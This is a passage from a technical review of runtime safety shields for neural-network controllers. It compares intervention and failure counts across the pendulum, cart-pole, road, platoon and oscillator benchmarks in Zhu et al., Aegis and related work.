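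Degree 2 can be restrictive for the pendulum because a bounded invariant of that degree is an ellipse, which must contain the whole square of start states. Under the 30° limits, the smallest circle around that square has a radius of 28.3°, which only just fits. Under a 23° limit on the angle, any ellipse that contains the square must extend past 40° per second. The pendulum must also never leave the ellipse under the verified program, which rules out many of the ellipses that fit. Splitting the start states among several branches lets each region cover fewer of them, but the method still found no adequate invariant of degree 2 within two hours.

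The platoon shows the opposite problem. Degree 2 was enough, and at degree 8 the solver would have faced more than 700,000 unknown coefficients.

A higher degree also makes the shield's check at each step take more computation. For the car, going from degree 4 to degree 8 multiplied the possible terms by seven and raised the overhead from 6.97% to 26.85%, while reducing interventions by only 4%. The trade-off was much better for the pendulum, with 24% fewer interventions for about one percentage point of added overhead. The number of terms doesn't fully explain the overhead, since the platoon's rose by less than a percentage point although its possible terms increased thirtyfold.

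These comparisons have no repeats, and a new synthesis can probably change the count by itself, as the quadcopter re-run suggested. The 4% reduction for the car is therefore weak evidence that the degree matters. A higher degree also doesn't guarantee a larger invariant, because the solver accepts any polynomial that meets the proof conditions and doesn't maximize the region. The 24% reduction for the pendulum is more convincing and fits the general pattern.

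### Two discrepancies

Zhu and colleagues used degree-4 invariants for their main results, which include 65 interventions for the pendulum. The degree-4 row of the degree test has 40,542, or 624 times as many. A single misprint can't explain the difference, because the degree test also has far more interventions than the main results for the car (128,851 versus 236) and the platoon (37,990 versus 1,080).

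The preprint and the published conference version contain the same numbers, and neither explains the gap. The degree itself can't explain it. The degree test may have used different safety limits, other networks, a verified program with fewer branches, or more simulated steps. The experiments with changed environments produced counts of a similar size, including 8,748 and 7,060 interventions for the altered pendulums and 108,320 for a car with an added obstacle. The degree test may therefore have used the large networks or the changed systems from those experiments, though this is only a guess. The supplementary report that the 2019 paper cites, or the researchers' code, might explain the gap.

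The other discrepancy is between the two papers' intervention counts for a pendulum with limits of 30° and 30° per second. Both report 41 failing runs, but the original shield intervened 414 times, while the shields averaged 50 interventions when Shi and colleagues re-ran the 2019 method. They don't comment on the difference.

Random variation in the synthesis is unlikely to explain the gap between the original 414 interventions and the average of 50 across ten repeats of the 2019 method. Every one of those repeats had more interventions than every repeat of Aegis, so each exceeded the Aegis average of 45. Since the ten repeats averaged 50, even allowing for rounding, none can have had more than about 105 interventions, about a quarter of the original count.

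The failure counts are identical here, as they were for the quadcopter, which suggests that both teams simulated the same network from the same start states. Both matches would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand. If they did use the same network and start states, the shields account for the whole difference in intervention counts, with the original shield intervening about ten times per failing run and the later ones about once.

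The printed programs, however, differ in the sign of one coefficient. Zhu et al. print formulas in which both coefficients are negative, so the motor pushes against the pendulum's lean and against its motion. The Aegis program for the pendulum is κ = −1.91η + 0.99ω, which pushes against the lean but in the direction of the motion. On an ordinary upright pendulum this would make the swings grow. The linear model that Shi and colleagues print is also unusual, because the angular velocity changes at a rate equal to the angle. By definition, the angle should change at a rate equal to the angular velocity. Swapping the two variables fixes this, but gravity then pulls the pendulum back towards the centre, as if it were hanging. The printed example may contain an error or use a different convention. But if it matches the simulation, the two papers studied different pendulums, and the identical count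 of 41 is a coincidence.

Neither explanation accounts for all the evidence, so the cause of the difference remains unknown. This matters when comparing the two designs, because the two results for the 2019 method differ by a factor of eight, while Aegis had only 10% fewer interventions on this pendulum than the re-run of that method.

### What the network does and doesn't determine

The clearest evidence about what determines the intervention count comes from tests that kept the network fixed and changed something else. With one network, stricter limits raised the count from zero to 414. On the 1.5-metre pendulum, a different shield design lowered it from 211 to 120. In the degree test, which presumably also kept the network fixed, the higher degree lowered it by almost 10,000. The physics probably matters too, although no test changed it alone.

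An intervention count therefore depends on the network, its safety limits, the physical system and the shield. Per-step rates of 0.001% on one pendulum and 0.8% on another are not a basis for ranking the two networks unless the rest of the set-up is the same. The 2019 results don't include enough of these details to explain the 40,542 interventions in the degree test, so that count is useful only for comparison with the degree-8 result beside it.

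## Cart-pole: many interventions for each failing run

The inverted pendulum's motor acts directly on the pendulum. On a cart-pole, the pole stands on a free joint on top of a cart that runs along a frictionless track, and the controller can only push the cart. To straighten a leaning pole, the controller must accelerate the cart in the direction of the lean, and every correction uses up some track.

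The state consists of the cart's position *x* and velocity *v*, and the pole's angle θ from upright and angular velocity ω. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, a run fails if the pole leans more than 30° or the cart moves more than 0.3 metres from the origin.

### The limits

The track limit can be stricter than the angle limit. Take a pole of length *l* with all its mass at the tip, leaning only slightly, on a cart with acceleration *a*. Gravity *g* increases the lean and the cart's acceleration reduces it, so $l\ddot\theta = g\theta - a$. The horizontal position of the tip is $p = x + l\theta$. When the two accelerations are added, the cart's push cancels out:

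$$\ddot p = a + (g\theta - a) = g\theta = \frac{g}{l}(p - x)$$

Now combine the tip's position and velocity into one number, $\xi = p + \dot p\sqrt{l/g}$. Its rate of change is

$$\dot\xi = \sqrt{g/l}\,(\xi - x)$$

Because the cart must stay within 0.3 metres of the centre, ξ keeps growing once it exceeds that distance, and no controller can save the run. For a one-metre pole at rest above a centred cart, this happens at a lean of 0.3 radians, or about 17°. A run can therefore be lost well before the cart-pole breaks either limit, so a shield has to act early.

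Shi and colleagues add velocity limits, which the 2025 revision of their paper sets at 0.5 metres per second for the cart and 0.5 radians per second for the pole. If the same one-metre pole starts at rest, leaning 5°, and the cart stays still, the pole exceeds its velocity limit after about 0.44 seconds, at a lean of about 10°. It would take about 0.79 seconds to reach 30°.

The 2024 version gives different limits: 90° for the pole's lean, 0.3 metres per second for its tip and 0.5 for the cart. But both versions report the same counts for this system, so at least one set of printed limits doesn't match the simulations.

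### Clustered or spread out

The 2019 neural policy, which had hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons, failed in 47 of 1,000 cart-pole runs without a shield. It failed in none with the Zhu et al. shield, which intervened 1,799 times. The shield intervened in 0.036% of all steps, but that is about 38 interventions for each run that failed without it. The number of interventions per failing run was about 1 for the quadcopter and for the pendulum with the 23° limit.

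The total of 1,799 interventions doesn't show how they were distributed across runs. If all of them fell in the 47 failing runs, the shield overrode the network for about 38 steps (0.38 seconds) in each. If they were spread evenly, the shield intervened once or twice in each of the 1,000 runs, and more than 950 of those would have stayed safe without it. The share of runs with at least one intervention could therefore be anywhere from 4.7% to 100%.

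Each account has a plausible mechanism. The proof requires only that the polynomial *E* doesn't increase while the verified program is in control, so a correction may leave the system near the edge of the invariant. If the network then repeats its action, the shield must intervene again, possibly for many steps. The shield may also intervene unnecessarily, when the network is about to leave the invariant but would have recovered.

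The shield also has more time to intervene on the cart-pole. The shielded network took 681 steps on average to settle it, compared with 7 for the quadcopter and 44 for the pendulum, and the verified program alone took even longer. Because the cart-pole takes nearly seven seconds to settle, it may spend much longer near the edge of the invariant.

Zhu and colleagues attributed the high intervention counts on two other benchmarks, an eight-car platoon and an oscillator, mainly to the networks' own safety problems. They didn't report a similar analysis for the cart-pole, although it had more interventions per failing run than the platoon. A count of the runs with at least one intervention would do much to show whether the same explanation holds for the cart-pole.

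The verified program has four branches and took 998 seconds to synthesize. Each extra branch enlarges the region the shield accepts, but this shield intervened far more often than the three-branch shield for the 23° pendulum.

### A longer pole and a larger network

Zhu and colleagues also lengthened the pole by 0.15 metres. As in their tests with altered pendulums, they kept a large network trained on the unchanged system and gave it a new shield. The network failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. The shield intervened 8 times and prevented all 3 failures.

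If the start states were the same with and without the shield, these numbers put the share of runs with an intervention between 0.3% and 0.8%. At most five runs had an intervention they didn't need. The shield rarely overrode this network, however the interventions are counted.

Compared with the first cart-pole result, failing runs fell by a factor of 16 and interventions by a factor of 225. Chance can't explain the drop in failures, since 3 failures in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate of at most about 0.9%. The better-trained network probably needs far fewer corrections, and shorter ones.

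But the experiment changed at least three things at once:

- **The network** had hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons instead of 300 and 200.
- **The physics** changed in a way that could help or hurt. A longer pole falls more slowly, which gives the controller more time. For the same lean, its tip is further from the cart, so the cart needs more track to get back under it.
- **The shield** had one branch instead of four, and its synthesis took 239 seconds.

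The change of shield isn't independent of the change of network. The synthesis imitates the network, so a better network may lead to a program with a larger invariant. This could explain some of the drop in interventions.

Networks of the same size needed thousands of interventions on the altered pendulums, while the large cart-pole network did much better on its altered system, so network size alone may not explain the result. Zhu and colleagues don't report how the large network did on the original cart-pole. Running it there would separate the effect of the network from that of the pole.

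### More failures, fewer interventions

Shi and colleagues tested one cart-pole with a network of 0.7 million neurons, by their count, and another with a network of 7 million. The table lists their counts beside those from 2019.

| Cart-pole test | Shield | Failing runs | Interventions | Per-step rate | Per failing run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Zhu et al., 2019 | 47 | 1,799 | 0.036% | 38.3 |
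| Pole 0.15 m longer | Zhu et al., 2019 | 3 | 8 | 0.00016% | 2.7 |
| Smaller network | 2019 method, re-run | 47 | 1,941 | 0.039% | 41.3 |
| Smaller network | Aegis | 47 | 1,133 | 0.023% | 24.1 |
| Larger network | 2019 method, re-run | 96 | 826 | 0.017% | 8.6 |
| Larger network | Aegis | 96 | 690 | 0.014% | 7.2 |

The number of failing runs matches the 2019 result exactly, as it did for the quadcopter and the pendulum, so the smaller network is probably the one from 2019. Extra velocity limits can only add failing runs, so for the counts to match, either the 2019 code already enforced those limits or every run that broke one also broke another limit.

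On the cart-pole, the intervention counts from the original 2019 shield and the re-run of its method differ by 8%, compared with 60% for the quadcopter and a factor of eight for the pendulum. The high count on the cart-pole is therefore not an accident of one synthesis. This agreement also makes the case for Aegis stronger here than on the quadcopter, where the original 2019 shield intervened less often than Aegis. With the smaller cart-pole network, Aegis intervened 42% less often than the re-run and 37% less often than the original.

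With the larger network, Aegis's advantage shrank to 16%. On both cart-poles, every repeat of the 2019 method had more interventions than every repeat of Aegis.

Aegis prevented the same 47 failures as the 2019 shield with 808 fewer interventions, so a good part of the 2019 shield's count was due to the shield and not the network. Aegis still needed 24 interventions per failing run, which is hard to attribute to one shield design. The number of interventions per failing run differed by a factor of three to five between the two cart-poles, but by a factor of at most 1.7 between shields.

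Failures and interventions rank the safety of the two cart-poles differently. The larger network failed in twice as many runs as the smaller one, 96 against 47, but the shields intervened less often on it, 826 times against 1,941 under the 2019 method and 690 against 1,133 under Aegis. The pattern holds under both shields, which have quite different rules for intervening, so the cause probably lies in the networks or the systems.

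The arithmetic behind the reversal is simple. If *R* is the number of runs with at least one intervention and *m* is the average number of interventions in such a run, then

$$I = R \times m$$

Under the 2019 method, the smaller network's 1,941 interventions could mean 47 runs with about 41 interventions each, and the larger network's 826 could mean 96 runs with about 9 each. The larger network would then have got into danger more often but recovered sooner. The smaller network may instead have triggered the shield in hundreds of runs that were never in danger. An intervention count combines how often a network needs correcting with how long each correction lasts, while a failure count reflects neither the length of corrections nor harmless overrides.

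Shi and colleagues treat the two cart-poles as separate systems, which may differ in their physical parameters as well as their networks, so comparing them is a poor test of the effect of network size. This doesn't weaken the point about ranking, which needs only two cases in which the measures disagree.

### A shield that plans its recovery

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Online Shielding*, tested a different kind of shield on a cart-pole. Later work calls the approach model predictive shielding. At every step, the shield simulates whether the system could still get back to safety after the network's next action, instead of storing an invariant for the whole range of operation.

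The design combines three controllers. The learned policy is the neural network that does the task. A linear-quadratic regulator, the same type of controller that Aegis starts from, balances the pole above a stationary cart, and a proof establishes a region of states from which it keeps the pole safe. The recovery policy is a second neural network, which learns to bring the system into that region. At each step, the shield proceeds as follows:

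1. Simulate one step under the learned policy.
2. From the state this leads to, simulate the recovery policy for up to 100 steps.
3. If the simulated system reaches the regulator's region without becoming unsafe on the way, carry out the learned policy's action.
4. If it doesn't, use the regulator when the system is already in its region, and the recovery policy otherwise.

The recovery policy needs no separate proof, because the shield relies on it only where a simulation has just shown that it works. Bastani proves that a system starting in a recoverable state stays safe indefinitely, provided the model is exact. Because the cart-pole behaves the same way anywhere on the track, the regulator's region can be computed once and moved with the cart.

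The task also differs from the benchmark in the table. The cart must travel to the right at a target velocity of 0.1, with no limit on its position, and the pole must stay within 0.15 radians (8.6°) of upright. Each network had one hidden layer of 200 neurons, and training used runs of 200 steps. The results come from 100 random runs.

Bastani measures safety as the share of visited states that are safe. Without a shield, this share was 1.0 in runs of 200 steps but 0.45 in runs of 1,000 steps, because the network behaved badly at cart positions that did not occur in training. A share of 0.45 doesn't mean that 55% of the runs failed, since the share would also be 0.45 if the pole fell in every run after 450 steps and never came back up.

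With the shield, every visited state was safe in both the short and the long runs, but the distance travelled was somewhat shorter. The printed range of start states doesn't fit this result. It extends to 0.5 in every variable, so if the angle is in radians, about 70% of the starts would be outside the 0.15 limit.

Bastani gives no total count of interventions but describes when each controller was in use. In the 200-step runs, the shield began with the regulator, which brought the pole upright, and then alternated between the learned policy and the recovery policy. In the 1,000-step runs, it always ended up using the regulator alone, which keeps the pole up but leaves the cart where it is.

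The 200-step runs are the clearest cart-pole evidence of overrides that weren't needed within the length of the run. The network kept every state safe on its own, yet the shield replaced its actions at the start and again later. These overrides weren't faults, because the shield's rule is to step in whenever the recovery policy couldn't rescue the system, whatever the network would have done next.

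The number of overrides therefore depends on how good the recovery policy is. When Bastani removed it, leaving the shield with only the regulator, the system stayed safe but the cart made no progress. Simulating 25 recovery steps greatly increased the distance travelled, and the results for 75 and 100 steps were about the same.

Bastani argues that proofs made in advance don't scale. One existing method took about 24 minutes to verify a cart-pole policy for 25 steps, and by extrapolation would take more than 10³⁰ years for 200 steps. This problem affects methods that follow the system step by step. An invariant covers all future steps at once, so the 2019 synthesis could prove its four-branch program safe for unlimited time in under 17 minutes. But that proof depends on the cart staying within 0.3 metres of the origin, and the cart in the online test travels without limit.

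With 100 recovery steps, planning raised the time to choose an action from 0.2 milliseconds for the network alone to 26.0 milliseconds. At the 10-millisecond time step of the 2019 benchmarks, the shield would miss every deadline on that computer. Bastani proposes a time limit after which the shield uses the backup controller. This keeps the guarantee, but the shield would then override the network whenever the check didn't finish in time.

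## Road vehicles: lane keeping, obstacle avoidance and platoons

The cart-pole totals do not show whether the interventions clustered in a few dangerous runs or were spread over many safe ones. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* comes close to answering this in a remark about one road benchmark, a platoon of eight cars. Another road test, with an added obstacle, has one of the highest intervention counts in the field.

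### The four models

The self-driving benchmark has one car on a road with a canal on each side. In the version that Shi and colleagues use, the car travels at constant speed. A run fails if the car's heading is 90° or more away from the direction of the road, or if the car gets too far from the centreline. The limit is 2.0 metres in one variant and 1.5 metres in the other. The controller can't move the car sideways, only turn it. The distance *d* from the centreline then changes at a rate that depends on the speed *v* and the heading angle η:

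$$\dot d = v \sin\eta$$

At 10 metres per second, a car with a heading error of 10° drifts sideways at 1.7 metres per second. Starting from the centreline, it exceeds the limit after about 1.2 seconds on the wider road and 0.9 seconds on the narrower one, unless the controller corrects its heading.

In the lane-keeping benchmark, the controller must keep a vehicle between the lane markers and near the middle of a lane that may curve. Zhu and colleagues treat the curvature as a disturbance, an outside influence that the controller doesn't choose. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car at 20 metres per second that fails to steer builds up a heading error of 2.3° every second. The model adds such effects to the system's rate of change as a vector *d*:

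$$\dot s = f(s, a) + d$$

The proof must then show that the system stays in the invariant for every *d* within fixed bounds, so it covers every bend up to a certain sharpness. Zhu and colleagues assume that engineers can estimate these bounds at runtime by fitting a normal distribution. A normal distribution has no largest value, so bounds fitted this way exclude some rare disturbances. For a road, the sharpest bend on the route would be a better bound.

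The runtime check must also allow for uncertain curvature. The published algorithm predicts a single next state, but the network's action could lead to any of a range of states, and the guarantee requires all of them to lie in the invariant. Over a step of 0.01 seconds, the range is small (about 0.02° of heading in the example), so the difference matters only at the very edge of the invariant.

In the platoon benchmarks, several vehicles drive in a line and must keep a safe distance apart. The four-car version has 8 state variables and the eight-car version has 16, or two per car, which would fit a model that tracks each car's spacing and relative speed.

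Shi and colleagues use only the four-car platoon. They limit four variables to 2.0, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.5, and describe each as the distance between two consecutive vehicles. Taken literally, this would make a platoon safer the closer its cars drove. Four cars also have only three gaps. The limits make more sense if each variable is a deviation from the intended spacing and the first car also follows a leading vehicle, but this is a guess.

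### The counts

| Road test | Shield | Failing runs | Interventions | Per-step rate | Per failing run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving | Zhu et al., 2019 | 61 | 236 | 0.0047% | 3.9 |
| Lane keeping | Zhu et al., 2019 | 36 | 64 | 0.0013% | 1.8 |
| 4-car platoon | Zhu et al., 2019 | 8 | 8 | 0.00016% | 1.0 |
| 8-car platoon | Zhu et al., 2019 | 40 | 1,080 | 0.022% | 27 |
| Self-driving, added obstacle | Zhu et al., 2019 | 203 | 108,320 | 2.2% | 534 |
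| Self-driving, 2.0 m | 2019 method, re-run | 35 | 147 | 0.0029% | 4.2 |
| Self-driving, 2.0 m | Aegis | 35 | 127 | 0.0025% | 3.6 |
| Self-driving, 1.5 m | 2019 method, re-run | 60 | 292 | 0.0058% | 4.9 |
| Self-driving, 1.5 m | Aegis | 60 | 139 | 0.0028% | 2.3 |
| 4-car platoon | 2019 method, re-run | 7 | 18 | 0.00036% | 2.6 |
| 4-car platoon | Aegis | 7 | 17 | 0.00034% | 2.4 |

The per-step rates assume the usual 5,000,000 steps, and no shielded run failed on any of these benchmarks.

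The number of failing runs also sets a minimum for the number of necessary interventions. If the network alone would fail, the shield's first intervention in that run is necessary, because the shield has changed nothing before then. Each failing run therefore contributes at least one necessary intervention:

$$\frac{I^*}{I} \;\ge\; \frac{F}{I}$$

In the 2019 results, at least 26% of the shield's interventions were necessary on the self-driving car, at least 56% in lane keeping, all of them on the four-car platoon, and at least 4% on the eight-car platoon. These figures assume that runs with and without the shield had the same start states and, for lane keeping, the same bends in the road.

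If the start states were the same, the shield on the four-car platoon intervened once in each of the 8 failing runs and never in the other 992. The 1,000 runs cover almost fourteen hours of simulated driving, and the verified program was in control for 0.08 seconds of it. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that this shield works when needed, and the assurance comes almost entirely from the proof.

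### A narrower road

Shi and colleagues found the same number of failing runs as the 2019 paper on the quadcopter, the pendulum and the cart-pole, but different numbers on the road benchmarks. The single car failed in 61 runs in 2019 and in 35 or 60 in the later tests, and the four-car platoon failed in 8 runs in 2019 and 7 in the later tests. Shi and colleagues' self-driving network also has two inputs, whereas the 2019 model has four variables. The two teams probably simulated different road systems, so comparisons within one paper are safest.

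Aegis intervened 14% less often than the re-run 2019 method with canals 2.0 metres from the centreline, and 52% less often with canals at 1.5 metres. On both roads, every repeat of the 2019 method had more interventions than every repeat of Aegis.

Narrowing the road raised the number of failing runs from 35 to 60. Interventions doubled under the 2019 method, from 147 to 292, but rose only from 127 to 139 under Aegis. This is possibly because the 2019 invariant has to fit between the start states and the canals, so a narrower road leaves it less room and the shield blocks more of the network's actions. The canals affect Aegis only through its coefficients and threshold, which stay fixed while the car is driving. Shi and colleagues don't say whether the same network drove on both roads, so a change of network could also explain some of the difference.

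On the four-car platoon, the 2019 method averaged 18 interventions and Aegis averaged 17. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0083) but amounts to only one override in five million steps. The original 2019 shield intervened less than either, with 8 interventions for 8 failing runs. As on the quadcopter, one run of the 2019 synthesis produced a more permissive shield than the later average.

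### Repeated corrections in the eight-car platoon

The eight-car platoon had five times as many failing runs as the four-car platoon but 135 times as many interventions. Both networks had hidden layers of 500, 400 and 300 neurons. The verified program had one branch for eight cars and four branches for four cars.

Zhu and colleagues report that in the eight-car simulations, after the verified program corrected an unsafe action, the network chose another at the next time step. The program had to keep correcting the network until the platoon reached states that the network could handle safely.

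A rough calculation shows why one correction may not be enough. Suppose a car is closing on the one in front at 0.8 metres per second, and the program's command reduces this closing speed by 3 metres per second every second. Each 0.01-second time step then removes only 0.03 metres per second, so if the network would let the gap go on shrinking, the program has to act for about 27 steps in a row before the gap stops shrinking. This happens to be the average number of interventions per failing run, although the speeds and braking rates in the simulation could be quite different.

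The shield is also coarse for a platoon. An action is a list of commands to the cars, and the shield accepts or replaces the whole list. If the command to one car would take the platoon out of the invariant, the verified program replaces every command for that step, even if the others were safe.

Zhu and colleagues blame the network for the high count, on the evidence that all the states in which the shield intervened were "indeed unsafe". They don't explain how they checked this, and the phrase could mean three different things:

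- **The platoon had already broken its spacing limits.** This can't be right, because no shielded run ever reached an unsafe state.
- **The network's action would have taken the platoon out of the invariant.** This is true of every intervention by definition, so it would be no evidence about the network.
- **The network alone would have gone on to break the limits from that state.** This would make every intervention necessary.

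The third meaning is the most likely. Zhu and colleagues say that only 74% of the interventions on the oscillator benchmark prevented an unsafe decision. Under the second meaning that figure would also have been 100%, so they must have applied a stricter test there, and they probably applied it to the platoon too.

If they did, the statement also implies where the interventions happened. If the network alone would have failed from the state of a run's first intervention, that run is one of the 40 failing runs, so interventions occurred in all 40 of those runs and in no others. The per-run intervention rate is then exactly 4.0%, although the total of 1,080 interventions on its own allows anything from 4% to 100%. The 40 runs averaged exactly 27 interventions each, or 0.27 seconds of override.

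This evidence favours clustering, and it is the best available for any of these benchmarks on the question the cart-pole left open. It depends on an unexplained check and on identical start states, and it covers only the 1,080 interventions in the main results, not the tens of thousands in the test of invariant degree.

Even if every intervention was necessary, the count doesn't depend only on the network, because the program's previous corrections also affect the state of the platoon. With the same network and the same 40 dangerous runs, a program that braked harder might have brought the cars back to manageable states in ten steps instead of 27.

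### The choice of correction in a cruise-control test

A later cruise-control experiment provides some evidence that the choice of correction matters. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), a car must follow another as closely as possible without crashing into it. At regular intervals, each car can accelerate, decelerate or keep its speed.

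To build this shield, Brorholt and colleagues divide the possible states into a grid of small cells (about 1.5 million in the cruise-control comparisons). For each cell and action, they simulate the system from evenly spaced points in the cell and record which cells it can reach. They treat the problem as a game in which the controller picks an action and an opponent picks any of the reachable cells. The algorithm repeatedly removes cells from which no action is sure to lead to a remaining cell. The cells left at the end are safe. The shield allows every action that can lead only to safe cells, and it isn't a verified program in the sense of the 2019 paper.

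The simulations start from a limited number of points and can miss a reachable cell, so the result isn't a proof. Brorholt and colleagues instead tested their shields statistically. They had an agent choose actions at random under the shield, because a trained agent might behave too well to challenge it. A random agent is a much harder test than a trained network that needs eight corrections in five million steps. For cruise control they found no crashes and estimated, with 99% confidence, that the probability of a safe run was between 99.9995% and 100%.

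When this shield blocks an action, several safe alternatives may remain. Brorholt and colleagues took one trained agent and compared four ways of choosing among them:

| Choice of replacement action | Interventions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.50 | 11,371 |
| To minimize interventions | 11.43 | 11,791 |
| To minimize cost | 17.43 | 10,768 |
| By the agent's own preference | 14.55 | 11,493 |

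The highest intervention count was 52% above the lowest, even though the agent and the set of allowed actions stayed the same. Different replacement actions put the car in different positions, which changes how soon the agent next needs correcting. The rule with the most interventions had the lowest control cost, and the rule with the fewest had the highest. Training the agent with the shield in place gave a cost of 6,912, far lower than any of these rules.

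The published table doesn't give the unit of the intervention count, 11.43, but it is probably an average per run. It can't be an average of the totals from the ten repetitions of the main experiments, because an average of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place. If it is per run, this agent needed far more interventions per run than most of the networks in the 2019 road benchmarks, which averaged between 0.008 and 1.1. But the agents, training and shields all differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about the shields.

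### An obstacle added after training

Zhu and colleagues also added an obstacle to the self-driving benchmark and required the car to avoid it. As with the altered pendulums, they kept the same network and gave it a new shield, which took 392 seconds to synthesize.

Without a shield, the car failed in 203 of 1,000 runs. With the new shield it failed in none, but the shield intervened 108,320 times, or about once every 46 steps. In the original self-driving benchmark, the shield intervened about once every 21,000 steps. Compared with that benchmark, 3.3 times as many unshielded runs failed, and there were 459 times as many interventions.

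If all the interventions fell in the 203 failing runs, the shield overrode the network for an average of 534 steps in each, or more than five seconds out of fifty. The interventions could also have been spread very unevenly. If 181 of the failing runs had one each, the other 22 would have averaged about 4,900, with the shield in control for nearly the entire run.

Such long conflicts are plausible here, though for a different reason than in the eight-car platoon. The platoon's network could control the cars again once the program had brought them back to familiar conditions. Training did not penalize the self-driving network for driving into the obstacle, so it may steer back towards its usual path each time the shield steers the car away. The shield would then have to keep intervening for as long as the obstacle is in the way.

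The pendulum with 30° limits also had a network trained under looser rules, but its shield intervened only 414 times. The upright position remained safe under the stricter limits, so the network and the shield still steered towards the same position. An obstacle, however, can make the network's usual path unsafe.

The factor of 459 can't be attributed to the obstacle alone, however. As with the altered pendulums, this test used a larger network than the original benchmark, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how often a shield overrode that network on the unchanged system. They also don't mention an obstacle in the degree test, where the car's count was even higher. If that test had no obstacle, the count can exceed 100,000 without one.

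A cautious shield may also have increased the number of overrides. The verified program for this test was a single linear formula with one invariant, which had to exclude the obstacle and both canals. An invariant defined by a single polynomial of limited degree may leave out much of the safe road around an obstacle, and the shield would then block many harmless actions. The published figures don't separate these unnecessary overrides from those that prevented a collision.

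Aegis has no comparable result. Its method needs a convex region, and a road with an obstacle in the middle isn't convex. The 2019 method probably doesn't have this restriction, although Shi and colleagues say it does. The 2019 solver relies on convexity in the polynomial's coefficients, meaning that a weighted average of two polynomials that meet the proof conditions also meets them. The region that such a polynomial describes can still bend around an obstacle, and the 2019 method did find a shield for this road.

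## The two extremes: seven systems with no interventions and an oscillator with 93,703

The obstacle test involved a danger that was absent from the network's training, but a shield can also intervene often on the same system that the network trained on. The main results of *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* cover fifteen systems. The shield intervened 93,703 times on one of them, an oscillator, which accounts for 96% of all the interventions in those results. It never intervened on seven of the others.

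The networks for the oscillator and for these seven systems all had hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons, and each took between 944 and 1,023 seconds to train, so neither hidden layer size nor training time can explain the difference in interventions.

### Seven systems without an intervention

| System | Controller's task | State variables | Steps to steady state | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
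| Satellite | Hold the satellite's orientation | 2 | 5.7 | 3.37% |
| DC motor | Regulate an electric motor | 3 | 11.9 | 2.03% |
| Tape drive | Regulate the movement of a tape | 3 | 3.0 | 2.63% |
| Magnetic pointer | Position a pointer with a magnet | 3 | 8.3 | 2.92% |
| Suspension | Damp the movement of a suspension | 4 | 4.7 | 8.71% |
| Glucose control | Keep a diabetic patient's blood glucose above a minimum | 3 | 2,464 | 5.23% |
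| Data-centre cooling | Keep three server racks below a set temperature | 3 | 14.6 | 4.69% |

The first five are linear time-invariant systems, in which the rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables and the action, with constant weights. Zhu and colleagues adapted them from earlier work and say little about them beyond their names, so the table lists the usual tasks for systems of that kind. Each state variable must stay between an upper and a lower limit. The glucose model uses polynomial equations to describe how glucose and insulin interact. In the data centre, each rack has its own cooling device but also sheds heat to its neighbours.

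Two of the limits are one-sided and may be easy to meet. If the network controls the insulin dose, it can keep glucose above the minimum by giving too little insulin, so zero interventions would not show that it protects the patient from high blood sugar. A data-centre controller can likewise stay within its limit by overcooling.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the lack of interventions to the simplicity of these systems, and the synthesis times fit that explanation. Each system needed only one linear formula, and synthesis took between 41 and 168 seconds, most of it spent querying the network.

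Six of the seven systems settled in fewer than 15 steps, which is less than 0.15 seconds of a 50-second run. The glucose system took 2,464 steps, the longest of all fifteen systems, and the shield still never intervened. Slow settling alone evidently doesn't cause interventions, which matters for the cart-pole, where it was one possible reason for the high number.

### What zero events in 1,000 runs can rule out

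Suppose that an event, such as a failure, has a true probability *p* in each run. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest *p* that is still compatible with zero events at the 95% confidence level makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

$$\ln(1-p) \approx -p \text{ for small } p \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

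Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 runs, it gives an upper limit of 0.3%, or about one run in 330. The limit applies to both the failure rate and the per-run intervention rate, since both counts were zero.

Zero interventions is the stronger result. It means that the network alone kept the system safe in all those runs, and never chose an action that would have taken the system out of a region usually smaller than the set of safe states. If Zhu and colleagues drew fresh start states for the unshielded runs, the two batches together give 2,000 safe runs of each network, and the upper limit on its failure rate falls to 0.15%.

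The 7,000 shielded runs also limit the sum of the seven systems' intervention rates. If $p_i$ is the chance of an intervention in one run of system $i$, the chance of none in all 7,000 runs is about $e^{-1000(p_1 + \dots + p_7)}$. At 95% confidence, the seven rates therefore add up to at most 0.3%, an average of at most 0.043% per system.

All these limits hold only for start states drawn the same way as in the test. If a network failed from every start state in a corner covering 0.1% of the permitted range, a batch of 1,000 random starts would miss that corner about 37% of the time. An operator whose system often started there would see far more failures than the limit implies. The verified program avoids this problem because its proof covers every start state in the model.

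### The filtered oscillator

The oscillator benchmark has 18 state variables. Two of them, *x* and *y*, belong to a switched oscillator, whose equations of motion change when the state crosses certain boundaries. The other 16 form a filter that smooths the signal and produces a single output, which must stay below a threshold.

Developers of software that computes a system's reachable states have long used this kind of model as a test case, including versions larger than the 18-variable one. *Linear Hybrid System Falsification With Descent* (2011) includes a 32-variable version with four sets of equations, and *Reachability analysis of linear hybrid systems via block decomposition* (2019) uses up to 1,024 filters.

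Zhu and colleagues nonetheless attribute the network's poor record to the model's complexity. The smoothing should help, since in the version in *JuliaReach* (2019) the output's amplitude shrinks as the filter grows. But a filter also delays the signal, which could make control harder. In a common design, each filter variable follows the one before it with a short lag. If each lag were 0.2 seconds, the output would trail the oscillator by about 3.2 seconds, or 320 time steps, and a controller that acts on the oscillator would have to respond long before the output came near the threshold. The delay is only a possible explanation, because Zhu and colleagues don't give the equations for this benchmark.

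Without a shield, the network failed in 371 of 1,000 runs, which is 46% of all the failing runs in the main results. Many runs crossed the threshold repeatedly in both directions. With the shield, the output never crossed it, but this took 93,703 interventions:

$$\frac{93{,}703}{5{,}000{,}000} = 1.87\% \qquad \frac{93{,}703}{371} \approx 253$$

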